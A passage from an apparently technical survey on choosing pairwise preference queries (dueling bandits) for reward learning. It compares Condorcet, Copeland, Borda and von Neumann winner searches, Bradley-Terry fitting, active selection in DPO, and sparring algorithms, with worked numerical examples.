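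Adding up these minimums gives a rough idea of what each conclusion costs:

| Conclusion | Pairs to settle | Minimum queries |
|---|---|---|
| There is no Condorcet winner | 1–2, 1–4, 1–5, 2–3, 2–5 | about 70 |
| Response 4 is a Copeland winner, perhaps tied | 1–5, 2–4, 3–4, 4–5 | about 230 |
| Response 4 is the only Copeland winner | 1–2, 1–3, 1–5, 2–3, 2–4, 2–5, 3–4, 4–5 | about 295 |

These totals allow a 5% chance of error on each pair separately, and they leave out the queries the learner uses to find out which pairs matter. Pairs 2–4 and 3–4 account for 91% of the second total and 71% of the third. Ruling out a Condorcet winner requires neither of them, and it takes less than a third as many queries as the second conclusion despite needing one more pair.

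### How many queries a Copeland search can need

The difficulty doesn't come only from inefficient algorithms. Bengs, Haddenhorst and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences*, prove that any method with a guaranteed error rate of δ must, in the worst case, use a number of queries of order

n² × ln(1/δ) / Δ²,

where every pair is more than Δ away from an even split. The worst case arises when the Copeland winner beats only about half of the other responses. This matches the noiseless count above, where a winner with nearly n/2 losses required almost every pair.

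Their algorithm, POCOWISTA, comes within a factor of about ln n of this limit. It gives each response a potential score, which is its wins so far plus the number of opponents it hasn't met. It takes the response with the highest potential score, pairs it with the strongest opponent it hasn't met, and repeats that query until the result is clear. The search ends when one response has at least as many wins as any other could still reach.

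Bengs and colleagues tested POCOWISTA on random matrices of 20 responses, with a permitted error rate of 5%. When every pair was at least as lopsided as 60–40, it used 3,621 queries on average, compared with 26,641 for an older algorithm, SAVAGE. On a harder set, which allowed pairs as close as 55–45, POCOWISTA averaged 69,218 queries and SAVAGE averaged 189,721. When the harder matrices were chosen to have a Condorcet winner, POCOWISTA's average fell to 20,599, but on the easier set a Condorcet winner made almost no difference. None of the algorithms named a wrong winner in these tests, so their guarantees are probably more conservative than necessary.

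A variant of POCOWISTA used only 9,346 queries on the harder set by assuming transitivity. Once a has beaten b, the variant also counts a as beating everything that b has beaten. It made no errors in these tests either, but its guarantee doesn't apply to overseers with cycles. In the five-response example, if response 1 beat response 4 and response 5 then beat response 1, the variant would count response 5 as beating response 4, even though response 4 wins that comparison 75–25.

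### Near-ties between good responses

A search for a Condorcet or Copeland winner can usually leave a near-tie between two weak responses unsettled, but it must settle one between the two best responses. Komiyama and colleagues include a matrix built from the sushi preferences of 5,000 people in Japan. Mildly fatty tuna beats all 15 other kinds, so it is both the Condorcet winner and the Copeland winner, but it beats ordinary fatty tuna by only 51.2% to 48.8%.

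By the formula above, settling that one pair takes at least 7,400 queries at a 5% error rate, while the winner's other 14 wins take about 300 in total. About 96% of the minimum number of queries therefore goes to choosing between two kinds of sushi that people like almost equally. A learner can't skip this pair, because fatty tuna beats every other kind except the winner, so no other loss can rule it out.

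A policy late in training is likely to produce many such cases. The analysis of CCB assumes there are no exact ties. Zoghi and colleagues defend this assumption for search rankers because such complex systems are unlikely to be indistinguishable. The assumption is poor for responses sampled from one policy, which often include copies. A developer can merge identical responses before making any queries, but close paraphrases are harder to detect.

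### Allowing ties or a tolerance

Arguably, a learner shouldn't have to settle a comparison that makes so little difference. One way to avoid this is to let overseers say that two responses are equally good. Bengs and colleagues define the Copeland score for this case. A response gets one point for each opponent against which "better" is the most common answer, and half a point for each against which "equal" is. POCOWISTA queries a pair until it is clear which of the three answers is most common.

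Letting overseers answer "equal" can save many queries. Suppose 30% of answers favor A, 25% favor B and 45% call them equal. Establishing that "equal" is the most common answer takes at least 140 queries at a 5% error rate. If overseers had to choose, and those who saw no difference split evenly, A would win 52.5% to 47.5%, and establishing that A wins would take about 1,700 queries.

However, the worst-case number of queries is still of order n²/Δ². Δ is now the gap in frequency between the two most common answers, so the difficult pairs are those where "equal" and "A is better" are almost equally common. Allowing ties helps most when overseers agree on what counts as a tie.

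A search could also accept a response that is nearly a Copeland winner. Zoghi and colleagues define an ε-Copeland winner as a response with at most 1 + ε times as many losses as the Copeland winner. With ε set to 1 in the five-response example, responses 1, 2 and 3 would be acceptable alongside response 4. But the tolerance applies to the number of losses, not to their margins, so their algorithm still has to determine which response wins each pair it samples. If there is a Condorcet winner, the tolerance has no effect, because any multiple of zero losses is zero. In the sushi data, the learner would still have to determine which of the two kinds of tuna is preferred.

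Zoghi and colleagues also mention a version of the Copeland score that disregards small differences, which is closer to what a developer would want. The threshold for a small difference needs careful choice because it can change the winner. If 60–40 counts as a tie in the five-response example, response 4 has one win and two ties, scoring 2. Responses 2 and 3 each have two wins and one tie, scoring 2.5, so they share first place and response 4 is no longer a Copeland winner.

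## Which pairs does a search for a Borda winner query, and what do score-based methods find?

The Borda score is a response's average win rate over its opponents, so a search for a Borda winner needs an accurate average for each leading response. To get one, the learner has to query pairs with weak opponents that a Condorcet or Copeland search would soon stop querying. It never has to determine which response wins a particular pair, because a 51–49 result and a 49–51 result contribute almost the same amount to the average.

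### Random opponents

To estimate a response's Borda score, the learner can compare it with an opponent drawn at random from the other responses. The probability that the response wins is its Borda score. Each response then works like a slot machine that pays out with a fixed probability, and any method for finding the best machine will find the Borda winner. Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, call this the Borda reduction.

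Jamieson and colleagues illustrate the appeal of the Borda winner with a contest between 30 T-shirt designs. Design C beats every other design 51–49, while design B always beats the other 28 and loses only to C. C is the Condorcet winner, but confirming that it beats B takes at least 10,600 queries at a 5% error rate. C's Borda score is 0.51 and B's is 0.98, so about ten queries on each against random opponents will usually separate them. Jamieson and colleagues think B should win.

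The five-response example is much harder. Leaving out self-comparisons, response 4 has a Borda score of 0.55, and responses 2 and 3 have 0.5375 each. When two scores are close to one half and differ by Δ, separating them with random opponents takes at least about

ln(1 / (2.4δ)) / Δ² queries per response,

where δ is the permitted chance of error. With δ at 5% and Δ at 0.0125, that comes to about 13,600 queries for each response. Showing that response 4 is a Copeland winner took about 230 in total.

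Many of these queries involve weak opponents. After the learner rules out responses 1 and 5, they still make up half the opponents of each remaining response. Comparisons with responses 1 and 5 don't help separate responses 2 and 4, which both win 25% of the time against response 1 and 75% of the time against response 5, but the learner can't know this in advance.

### An elimination algorithm

A standard way to run the search is successive elimination. In the version that Jamieson and colleagues use, all responses start as active, and each round has three steps:

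1. Draw one opponent at random from all the responses, including those already eliminated.
2. Compare every active response with that opponent and update its average.
3. Eliminate any response whose average is below that of another active response by more than n/(n − 1) × √(2 ln(4nt²/δ) / t), where t is the number of rounds so far.

The search ends when one response is left. In the five-response example, with δ at 5%, it would eliminate response 5 after about 5,100 rounds and response 1 after about 6,500. Eliminating responses 2 and 3 would take about 656,000 rounds, or well over a million queries. The formula is conservative because it has to hold at every round and for every response at once.

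A cleverer choice of pairs can't help much in general. Jamieson and colleagues prove that, when all the preference probabilities lie between 3/8 and 5/8, any method with a guaranteed error rate needs a number of queries at least proportional to

ln(1/(2δ)) × (sum of 1/Δ² over all responses except the winner),

where Δ is now each response's distance from the winner's Borda score. Elimination with random opponents comes within a logarithmic factor of this. If every rival trails the winner by at least some fixed amount, the total grows only in proportion to n, compared with n² for the hardest Copeland searches. Candidates of similar quality lose this advantage, because the gaps between their scores are small.

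### Looking for the opponents that matter

The lower bound allows for any preference matrix in that range, but some matrices have structure that a learner can use. Suppose the two leading responses out of 30 do equally well against every opponent but one, against which their chances of winning differ by 0.2. Their Borda scores differ by 0.2/29, or about 0.007, so separating them with random opponents takes around 45,000 queries per response. If the learner knew which opponent to use, it would need about 50 per response. Trying all 28 other responses would take about 1,500 per response.

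Jamieson and colleagues built an algorithm around this idea, called Successive Elimination with Comparison Sparsity (SECS). For any two active responses a and b, n − 1 times the difference in their Borda scores equals

2p(a,b) − 1 + sum of [p(a,c) − p(b,c)] over every other response c.

SECS estimates the terms in the sum, keeps only the k largest in absolute value, and eliminates b if this partial total clearly favors a. It also applies the ordinary elimination rule. Its guarantee requires the omitted terms to be small compared with the partial total, at least for rivals whose Borda scores are close to the winner's.

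In tests on two sets of web-search rankers, SECS needed as few as half the queries of ordinary elimination and never returned the wrong ranker. However, Jamieson and colleagues used a less cautious threshold than their proof requires, and they removed one ranker from the larger set because its Borda score was too close to the winner's.

Cyclic preferences can also make the shortcut fail, because the opponent that separates two responses most clearly may favor the one with the lower average. In the five-response example, the direct comparison between responses 4 and 3 contributes +0.2 in favor of response 4, and the other opponents contribute −0.5 (response 1), +0.35 (response 2) and 0 (response 5). The total is +0.05, so response 4 is ahead. With k set to 1, SECS would add only the −0.5 to the direct comparison, get −0.3, and discard response 4, the Borda winner.

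### Why regret grows faster than in an ordinary bandit problem

When a service shows both responses to a live user, each query against a weak opponent gives that user a weak response. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, define the regret of a query as the Borda winner's score minus the average score of the two responses shown. They prove that, in the worst case, total regret over T queries grows at least in proportion to n^(1/3) × T^(2/3), and they give an algorithm that matches this up to logarithmic factors. In an ordinary bandit problem, regret can grow as slowly as √T, which is 1,000 over a million queries, compared with 10,000 for T^(2/3).

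In the proof's example, half of the options are good and half are bad. Two good options tie, as do two bad ones, and a good option beats a bad one 90% of the time, so the good options have Borda scores of about 0.7 and the bad ones about 0.3. One good option is slightly better than the rest because it beats bad options with probability 0.9 + ε.

To find that option, a learner has to compare each good option with bad ones, because comparisons between good options are all even. Every such query adds about 0.2 to the regret. Detecting a difference of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² queries per option, so the search adds about n/ε² in total. Skipping the search and settling on the wrong good option adds about ε per query, or εT over T queries. The two totals are equal when ε is (n/T)^(1/3), and both are then n^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

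Saha and colleagues allow preferences to change from one query to the next, but the example also works when preferences stay fixed. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) also proves a T^(2/3) lower bound for fixed preferences, in a model that predicts each preference from features of the options.

The regret from exploring largely disappears if users can ignore the worse response. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (Hilgendorf, 2018) uses weak regret, which counts only the better of the two responses shown, and gives an algorithm whose regret grows no faster than √(nT ln n). Such a learner can keep pairing the response it currently rates highest with a random opponent, which provides the information it needs while adding little regret.

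### Which opponents count as random?

With language models, the developer also has to decide what "a random opponent" means. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) extends the Borda search to many prompts at once. Its method estimates each response's Borda score for each prompt and how uncertain that estimate is. It then picks the prompt whose value is most uncertain and compares the response whose estimate is most optimistic against one drawn uniformly from the available responses.

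Uniform draws make sense for a short list of candidates, but not for all possible text. *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2023), which studies a similar method, concedes that a uniformly chosen sequence of words is likely to be gibberish. Any sensible answer would beat it, so the developer would learn very little from the comparison.

The natural alternative is to draw opponents from the policy. Halpern and colleagues define the Borda score relative to whatever distribution supplies the opponents, so the winner can change with the policy. Suppose a policy gives response 1 half the time and each of the other four responses an eighth of the time. If we count self-matches as ties, response 5 now has the highest score (0.64), followed by response 3 (0.61), while response 4 falls to 0.43. Sampling response 1 more often has the same effect here as adding clones of it to the list.

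### What a Bradley-Terry fit finds

Most developers fit Bradley-Terry scores instead of estimating Borda scores, and the fit returns scores even when the preferences contain cycles. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) points out that in such cases it is unclear whether the scores recover the real preferences.

With equally many queries on every pair, the fitted scores put the responses in Borda order. Let N(a,b) be the number of queries on a pair, and let q(a,b) be the probability that the fitted scores predict. At the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. With enough data, this means that for every response a,

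sum of N(a,b) × q(a,b) over b = sum of N(a,b) × p(a,b) over b.

If all the N(a,b) are equal, they cancel, and the right-hand side becomes n − 1 times the Borda score of a. Adding an even self-match to both sides makes the left-hand side the sum of 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))) over all n responses, which increases with r(a). A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score, even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong.

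Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo, whose work Bradley and Terry later rediscovered. They also extend the result to opponents drawn from any fixed distribution. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves the same link to Borda when overseers differ in unrecorded ways.

The model can order the responses correctly and still get individual predictions badly wrong. In the five-response example, equal sampling gives response 4 a score of 0.16 and response 1 a score of −0.18. The model therefore predicts that response 4 beats response 1 with probability 0.58, but the actual probability is 0.25.

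### How the choice of queries changes the scores

If some pairs get more queries than others, the N(a,b) terms no longer cancel, and the fitted order may differ from the Borda order. For example, a developer might run RUCB, the Condorcet search described earlier, on the five responses and then fit Bradley-Terry scores to the resulting data, most of which are comparisons between a response and its strongest challenger.

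| | Borda score | Fitted score, equal queries | Fitted score, RUCB's queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.444 | −0.18 | 0.11 |
| Response 2 | 0.538 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Response 3 | 0.538 | 0.12 | −0.32 |
| Response 4 | 0.550 | 0.16 | −0.33 |
| Response 5 | 0.431 | −0.22 | 0.43 |

Response 5 goes from last place to first, and response 4 from first to last, even though the overseer's preferences are identical in both columns. RUCB uses a fifth of its queries to compare response 5 with response 1, and response 5 almost always wins. Most of response 4's comparisons are also with response 1, which beats response 4.

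This can happen without any cycle. In the earlier example from Xing, the majorities rank A first, B second and C third, but the fitted scores put B first. The log-odds are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C and 0.5 for B over C.

For small log-odds, the best fit is close to a least-squares fit in which each pair's weight is its share of the queries. With equal shares, each response's score is the average of its log-odds against all three responses, counting zero for itself:

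- A: (0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.067
- B: (−0.1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.133
- C: (−0.1 − 0.5) / 3 = −0.200

Xing treats B's lead as a failure caused by uneven attention. It may be, but a Borda count would also put B in the lead. B's average chance of winning is 0.549, against 0.525 for A, because B beats C much more easily.

Changing each pair's share of the queries can give A the highest score again. If A–B and A–C get equally many queries, A scores higher than B only when each of those pairs gets more than three times as many as B–C. A rule that favors near-ties would tend to shift the shares in that direction. A rule that favors large gaps would concentrate on B–C, and with 80% of the queries on that pair, B's lead over A would double. Even with honest answers from the same overseers, a developer who fitted scores to the results would train the policy toward different responses depending on the rule.

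An adaptive rule can therefore change which solution the scores approach, even with unlimited queries, because it uses the current scores to choose the pairs whose results then update them. A developer can correct for this by recording the probability of choosing each pair and dividing each result's weight by it. The algorithm of Saha and colleagues does this to get unbiased estimates of Borda scores from uneven queries. The correction works only if every pair keeps some chance of being chosen, and rarely chosen pairs make the estimates noisy. It can't fix the RUCB data above, because some pairs have almost no queries.

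### How uneven are real preferences?

Xing's example works only if the log-odds differ greatly from those that any single set of scores would predict. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of departure in 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. When two models are closely related, the stronger one wins more often than Bradley-Terry scores predict. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. For different versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted.

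A factor of 1.37 is probably too small to reverse many rankings. Suppose B and C are versions of one model, A is unrelated and slightly better than both, and every pair gets the same number of queries. When the log-odds are small, this factor would put B above A only if A's lead over B were less than about an eighth of B's lead over C. Bakshi and colleagues found that correcting for the effect hardly changed the leaderboard's order.

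They hypothesize that the problem may also affect reward models, because training data often mix pairs of responses from one policy, which are very similar, with pairs from different models. Their votes compare models across many prompts, whereas a reward model has to score individual responses.

### Active selection for reward models

Methods that choose queries for a reward model usually try to reduce its uncertainty. In the simplest setting, the model predicts each preference from features of the pair, using learned weights. Two common classical designs are D-optimal design, which picks the queries that most shrink the overall range of plausible weights, and G-optimal design, which picks those that reduce the largest uncertainty about any pair.

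Zhao and Jun object that both designs look only at how wide each confidence interval is, and not at where it lies. Suppose the interval for one pair's score difference runs from 0.5 to 2.5, and the interval for another runs from −0.1 to 0.3. The first is much wider, but the learner already knows which response is better. Their design therefore chooses the shares of queries that minimize the largest value, over all pairs, of

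uncertainty about the score difference / size of the score difference.

The true differences are unknown, so their algorithm estimates them as it goes. They prove that the leading term in the number of labels it needs is close to the best possible. Because the design adapts to the actual differences, it can save queries when most pairs are easy, unlike designs built for the worst case.

The proof assumes that one list of weights gives the right direction for every pair, and that no pair is exactly tied. In their basic setup, each prompt has only two responses, so a cycle on a single prompt can't arise. They note that a developer with more responses can split them into pairs. But if each score depends on only one response, no weights will get every pair in a cycle right. The rule would keep returning to pairs the model can't fit, and the extra queries would shift the scores as they did in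 the examples above.

It is also uncertain how much active selection helps in practice. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it in online direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. The query rule kept the prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write, then chose the pairs with the largest gap in the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities. The paper compared this rule with random pairs under the same labeling budget, using several judges and four policies with up to 7 billion parameters.

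The active rule had no consistent advantage over random selection in win rate, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. With GPT-5-mini as the judge and Qwen3-1.7B as the policy, it did worse than random selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that responses sampled from the current policy are already informative enough for random pairs to work well.

The active rule seemed to prevent some failures. When Gemma-2B was trained to be harmless, random selection reduced its average accuracy on standard benchmarks by about 10 to 12 percentage points with two of the judges, although the results varied widely between runs. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. The difference was much smaller for the stronger policies.

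These results don't rule out other methods. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, which favors large gaps, so their results aren't evidence against the near-tie queries that Zhao and Jun recommend. But random selection has an advantage that win rates don't measure. If a developer draws both responses independently from a fixed policy, a Bradley-Terry fit has a known target, the Borda order against that policy's responses. An adaptive rule loses that guarantee, so its gains need to outweigh the loss.

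### Swiss-style tournaments

Matching candidates of similar strength can also save queries. Xu and colleagues first ran a round-robin tournament, in which GPT-4-Turbo compared every pair of 20 models, and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 96.4% with Chatbot Arena, compared with 95.0% for a ranking based on comparisons with a single baseline model, after both methods corrected for response length.

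Adding a model to a round robin requires matches against every existing model. Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM) needs fewer matches and borrows from chess tournaments that pair players with similar records. It uses the current Bradley-Terry scores to choose the new model's next opponent, much like a binary search. Placing a model on a leaderboard of M models takes about log₂ M matches, so 5 are enough for a leaderboard of 20. The resulting rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as those from the full round robin.

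This works only if the candidates lie roughly on a single scale, so that beating a middling opponent is good evidence of being better than everyone below it. That was a reasonable assumption for the 20 models, whose average win rates contained no cycles, but it can fail badly on a single prompt. In the five-response example, responses 4, 2, 3 and 5 rank consistently in that order. Suppose a simple halving search then places response 1 among them, starting from either of the two middle responses. If it starts with response 2, response 1 will probably win, then beat response 4 and finish at the top. If it starts with response 3, response 1 will probably lose, then lose to response 5 and finish at the bottom.

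## Which pairs does a search for a von Neumann winner query?

A von Neumann winner is a lottery over responses, so a search for one has to find which responses belong in it and with what probabilities. These probabilities depend on the sizes of the majorities, so the learner may have to query a pair thousands of times even if its winner was clear after twenty queries.

### Checking a lottery

Suppose someone proposes a lottery and the learner only has to check that its weighted sum of margins is at least 0 against every response. Responses with a probability of zero drop out of the sum. The check therefore uses only pairs with at least one member in the support, the set of responses to which the lottery gives positive probability. If s of the n responses are in the support, the number of such pairs is

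s(s − 1)/2 + s(n − s).

The first term counts pairs inside the support, and the second counts pairs with one response inside it and one outside. For a support of three, 100 responses give a total of 294 of the 4,950 pairs, and 30 responses give 84 of 435. A support of one gives n − 1 pairs, the same number needed to prove that a response is the Condorcet winner.

In the five-response example, the von Neumann winner is an even lottery over responses 1, 2 and 3, so all ten pairs matter except 4–5. The Copeland and Borda scores both use that pair. If response 5 always beat response 4, all five responses would tie as Copeland winners and response 5 would become the Borda winner, but the von Neumann winner would stay the same.

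A real search is harder than this check because the learner doesn't know the lottery's support at the start. Borda scores are a poor guide to it. Response 1 is in the support despite having the second-lowest score of the five, while response 4 has the highest score and is not in the support.

Knowing the support and the winner of every pair still isn't enough to find the von Neumann winner. In the earlier cycle where A beats B 90–10 and the other two majorities are 60–40, an even lottery over the three options wins only 40% of its comparisons with A.

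A von Neumann winner ties exactly with every response in its support. It loses to none of them, and because it ties with itself, its results against them average to a tie, so it can't beat any of them either. No finite number of noisy judgments can confirm an exact tie, so the learner can show only that a lottery is close to a von Neumann winner.

### How many responses a lottery needs

When the von Neumann winner is unique, its support has an odd number of members. Lu and Kijima (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Identifying the Nonredundancy of Nontransitive Games in Dueling Bandits*, draw on Irving Kaplansky's proof that optimal play in a symmetric zero-sum game can require every option only if the number of options is odd. This explains why the lotteries in the web-search data contained one, three or five rankers.

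Lu and Kijima illustrate the even case with a four-option version of rock-paper-scissors. Option 1 beats 2 and 3, option 2 beats 3 and 4, option 3 beats 4, and option 4 beats 1. Option 3 is useless, because option 2 has the same results against 1 and 4 and also beats 3.

They then ask how many queries it takes to decide whether a game needs all its options. A game with three options needs all of them if and only if they form a cycle, so the learner only has to find out which option wins each pair. The number of queries is proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest margin. For the cycle with majorities of 90–10, 60–40 and 60–40, the minimum is about 215 queries at a 5% error rate per pair, nearly all of them on the two 60–40 pairs.

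With five or more options, knowing which option wins each pair is no longer enough, because each probability in the lottery depends on several margins at once. Lu and Kijima's algorithm queries every pair equally often. Its guaranteed limit on the number of rounds grows as the smallest probability in the lottery shrinks, until that probability reaches a tolerance the user sets. The limit grows because an option with a 1% probability is hard to tell from one with zero probability.

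### What it takes to exclude a response

The five-response example has this problem in reverse, since response 5 only just misses the lottery. Writing m(a,b) for the margin of a over b, the earlier formula for a cycle of three means that the lottery beats response 5 if

m(2,3) × m(1,5) + m(3,1) × m(2,5) + m(1,2) × m(3,5) > 0.

With the true margins, this total is −0.475 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.025, so small errors in the six margins can push it below zero. By the usual normal approximation, showing that it is positive at a 5% error rate takes at least about 50,000 queries, even if the learner divides them optimally among the six pairs. Excluding response 4 takes at least 8,200 queries.

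The best division of those 50,000 queries differs sharply from what a search for any of the other targets would use. About 30% go to pair 2–3, 16% each to pairs 1–2, 1–3, 2–5 and 3–5, and 6% to pair 1–5. All six pairs have majorities of 75–25 or more. Pair 2–3 gets the most queries because its margin determines the probability of response 1, which loses to response 5 almost every time. The near-ties 2–4 and 3–4, which take up most of the Copeland search, get no queries.

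### Settling for an approximate winner

Few developers would run 50,000 queries to find out whether a response belongs in a lottery that beats it only 50.8% of the time. Dudík and colleagues define an ε-approximate von Neumann winner as a lottery whose margin against every response is at least −ε. With ε = 0.1, such a lottery wins at least 45% of its comparisons with any response.

The simplest way to find one is to query every pair equally often, estimate the preference matrix and compute the von Neumann winner of the estimate. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, prove that a method of this kind works for any zero-sum game. If the two players have n and k options, it needs

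8 ln(2nk/δ) / ε²

observations of each combination, where δ is the permitted chance of failure.

Preference matrices need only about a quarter as many. If every estimated margin is within ε of the truth, a lottery that loses to nothing in the estimated matrix can lose by at most ε in the real one. A standard inequality for averages (Hoeffding's) then gives

2 ln(n(n − 1)/δ) / ε² queries per pair.

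Any lottery is known to tie with itself, which avoids the second error that uncertainty about the two players' payoffs adds in a general game. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 5%, five responses need about 1,200 queries per pair, or 12,000 in total, and thirty responses need about 850,000 in total. Improving the guarantee from 45% to 49% takes 25 times as many queries, and Maiti and colleagues prove that this 1/ε² growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

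An approximate winner can give very different responses from the exact one, because the 45% standard limits only how often it can lose to any one response. In the five-response example, a lottery could pick response 1 with probability 1/6 and responses 3 and 4 with probability 5/12 each. It ties with responses 1, 3 and 4, beats response 5, and wins 47.9% of the time against response 2. It therefore meets the standard, even though it never picks response 2 and often picks response 4, which the exact winner never picks.

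With this tolerance, near-ties take far fewer queries. In the sushi data, settling which of the top two kinds of tuna wins takes at least 7,400 queries, but either would do as an approximate winner. Showing that mildly fatty tuna wins at least 45% of the time against ordinary fatty tuna takes about 275 queries, and showing the same for ordinary fatty tuna against mildly fatty tuna takes about 730.

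Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that a very small change in a probability close to one half can greatly alter a Copeland ranking. A von Neumann winner's guarantee is more stable. If no margin changes by more than 0.02, no response beats the old lottery by more than 0.02, although the exact winner may now include different responses.

Because infinitely many lotteries can meet the standard, methods for identifying a single best option don't carry over directly. *Pure Exploration with Infinite Answers* (2025) studies this type of identification problem and shows that its general framework covers the search for an approximate equilibrium. In that search, one learner chooses both players' options, just as one learner chooses both options in a preference query.

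### Sparring

A learner can also approach the von Neumann winner without estimating the matrix. One method is sparring, which Ailon and colleagues suggested in 2014 and Dudík and colleagues worked out in detail. Two copies of a bandit algorithm play against each other, and each supplies one of the two responses compared in every query. The copy whose response wins gets a reward of +1, and the other gets −1.

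The bandit algorithm has to be a no-regret learner. Over a long run, its average reward must come close to that of the best fixed response against the same sequence of opponents, even if the opponents keep changing. A simple one that nearly satisfies this is Exp3, which Hilgendorf describes. With Exp3, a round of sparring has four steps:

1. Each learner gives every response a probability proportional to exp(η × score). All scores start at zero, and η is a small positive number that controls how fast the probabilities change.
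2. Each learner draws a response from its own probabilities.
3. The overseer compares the two responses.
4. The winning learner adds 1/p to the score of the response it drew, where p is the probability it had given that response. The losing learner subtracts 1/p from the score of its own.

Dividing by p makes up for how rarely a learner tries responses with low probabilities. On average, each score then changes as much as it would if the learner tried every response in every round.

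Here are three rounds on a cycle in which A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, with η set to 0.2. Both learners start with equal probabilities, and the last two columns show the percentages for A, B and C after each round.

| Round | First learner draws | Second learner draws | Winner | First learner afterward | Second learner afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A | 48, 26, 26 | 39, 22, 39 |
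| 2 | A | C | C | 37, 31, 31 | 31, 17, 52 |
| 3 | B | C | B | 29, 46, 24 | 37, 20, 42 |

After the first round, the first learner favors A. The second learner beats A with C in the next round and shifts toward C, and then the first learner beats C with B. If the first learner keeps favoring B, the second does best by moving toward A. Each learner keeps shifting toward the option that beats the other's favorite, so the probabilities in any one round can be far from a third each. A long run would use a much smaller η, around 0.01 for 10,000 queries, so that the probabilities change less in each round.

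The average of each learner's lotteries over all rounds approaches the von Neumann winner. Suppose each learner's average reward comes within r of what the best fixed response would have averaged against the same opponents. Because the two learners' rewards always sum to zero, the best response's reward against the first learner's average lottery and the best response's reward against the second's add up to at most 2r. Neither reward can be negative, because every lottery ties with itself, so at least one response at least ties with it. So no response beats either average lottery by more than 2r, and r shrinks as the run gets longer.

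This also gives the right probabilities when the majorities differ in size. In the cycle with a 90–10 majority, the averages would approach 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, although neither learner estimates a margin.

### Where sparring sends its queries

If both learners played the exact von Neumann winner of the five-response example, they would draw each of the pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 in two ninths of the rounds, and they would both draw the same response in the remaining third. The developer doesn't have to pay for judgments in those self-matches, since the expected result is a tie and both learners can record a reward of zero.

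Sparring reaches this pattern slowly. The even lottery beats responses 4 and 5 by margins of only 0.033 and 0.017, so the learners lose very little by continuing to draw these responses and get little evidence against them. By contrast, a response that loses heavily to the lottery soon becomes rare.

Dudík and colleagues measure regret against the single response that would have done best against everything the learner showed. After T queries on pairs (a,b), the regret is the largest value, over all responses c, of

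sum of [m(c,a) + m(c,b)] / 2 over all T queries.

In the five-response example, each query that shows response 4 against itself would add 0.5 to the regret, because response 1 beats it by that margin. Sparring keeps the total regret to order √(nT), apart from a logarithmic factor. This is the rate for ordinary bandit problems, and it grows more slowly than the T^(2/3) of the Borda search. A Borda learner has to seek out weak opponents to measure its averages, while a sparring learner gets the relevant opponents from the other learner. The two regrets measure distance from different targets, though, so a lower total doesn't make one learner better.

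The average lottery after T queries is an approximate winner with ε of order √(n ln(n/δ)/T). For a fixed ε, the number of queries therefore grows roughly in proportion to n, compared with n² for estimating the whole matrix. This advantage may not appear on short lists, because with the constants in the proofs, sparring has the better guarantee only when there are at least several hundred responses.

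### Many prompts and large policy classes

Dudík and colleagues designed their method for settings where the right choice depends on the context, which here would be the prompt. They consider a set of policies, each a rule that assigns a response to every prompt. The margin between two policies is the average, over prompts, of the margin between their responses. A von Neumann winner is a lottery over policies that beats or ties every policy in the set.

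Each learner now draws a policy's choice for the current prompt, and one judgment provides information about every policy that would have made the same choice. The regret is of order

√(nT ln(N/δ)),

where N is the number of policies and n is the number of responses per prompt. Because N appears only inside a logarithm, going from a million policies to a billion raises the bound by about 19% with δ at 5%. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the prompts and preferences.

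Sparring takes a lot of computing time because it has to update a separate weight for every policy. Dudík and colleagues give two other algorithms that avoid this by using an ordinary classification algorithm to search the set of policies. Both query random pairs during an exploration phase and then compute the lottery from the results. They need on the order of n² ln(N/δ)/ε² queries, and their regret grows with T^(2/3) instead of √T. Random pairs are more practical for the many companies whose systems can't update a query rule after every judgment.

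The guarantee covers averages over prompts. If the set contains only some of the possible policies, the lottery may lose badly on one prompt and make up for it on others. For the guarantee to hold on each prompt, the set must include, for any prompt where the lottery is weak, a policy that exploits that weakness and matches the lottery on all other prompts.

### Faster searches for easier matrices

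The √(nT) bound is for the worst possible matrix. *Instance-dependent Regret Bounds for Dueling Bandits* (Balsubramani, Karnin and colleagues, 2016) reduces it to order √(sT), plus a constant that depends on the matrix, when the von Neumann winner is unique and has a support of size s. With 100 responses and a support of three, the part that grows with T shrinks by a factor of nearly six. The algorithm estimates the matrix, drops responses that can no longer belong to the support, and has the two learners compete over the rest.

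The constant can be large if some response only just misses the support, as response 5 does. If a response in the support has an exact copy, the winner is no longer unique and the guarantee doesn't apply. Merging identical responses first would restore the guarantee in most cases.

In games where each player has two options, Maiti and colleagues find lotteries with a payoff close to the game's value using as few as about 1/ε observations, instead of 1/ε². That saving doesn't help with preference queries, because any lottery paired with itself has a payoff of exactly zero, which is the game's value. Finding a lottery that no response can beat by more than ε is a separate task, and their observation count for it still grows as 1/ε² when the solution mixes several options. Their detailed analysis also requires one player to have only two options, while a preference cycle gives both players at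 least three.

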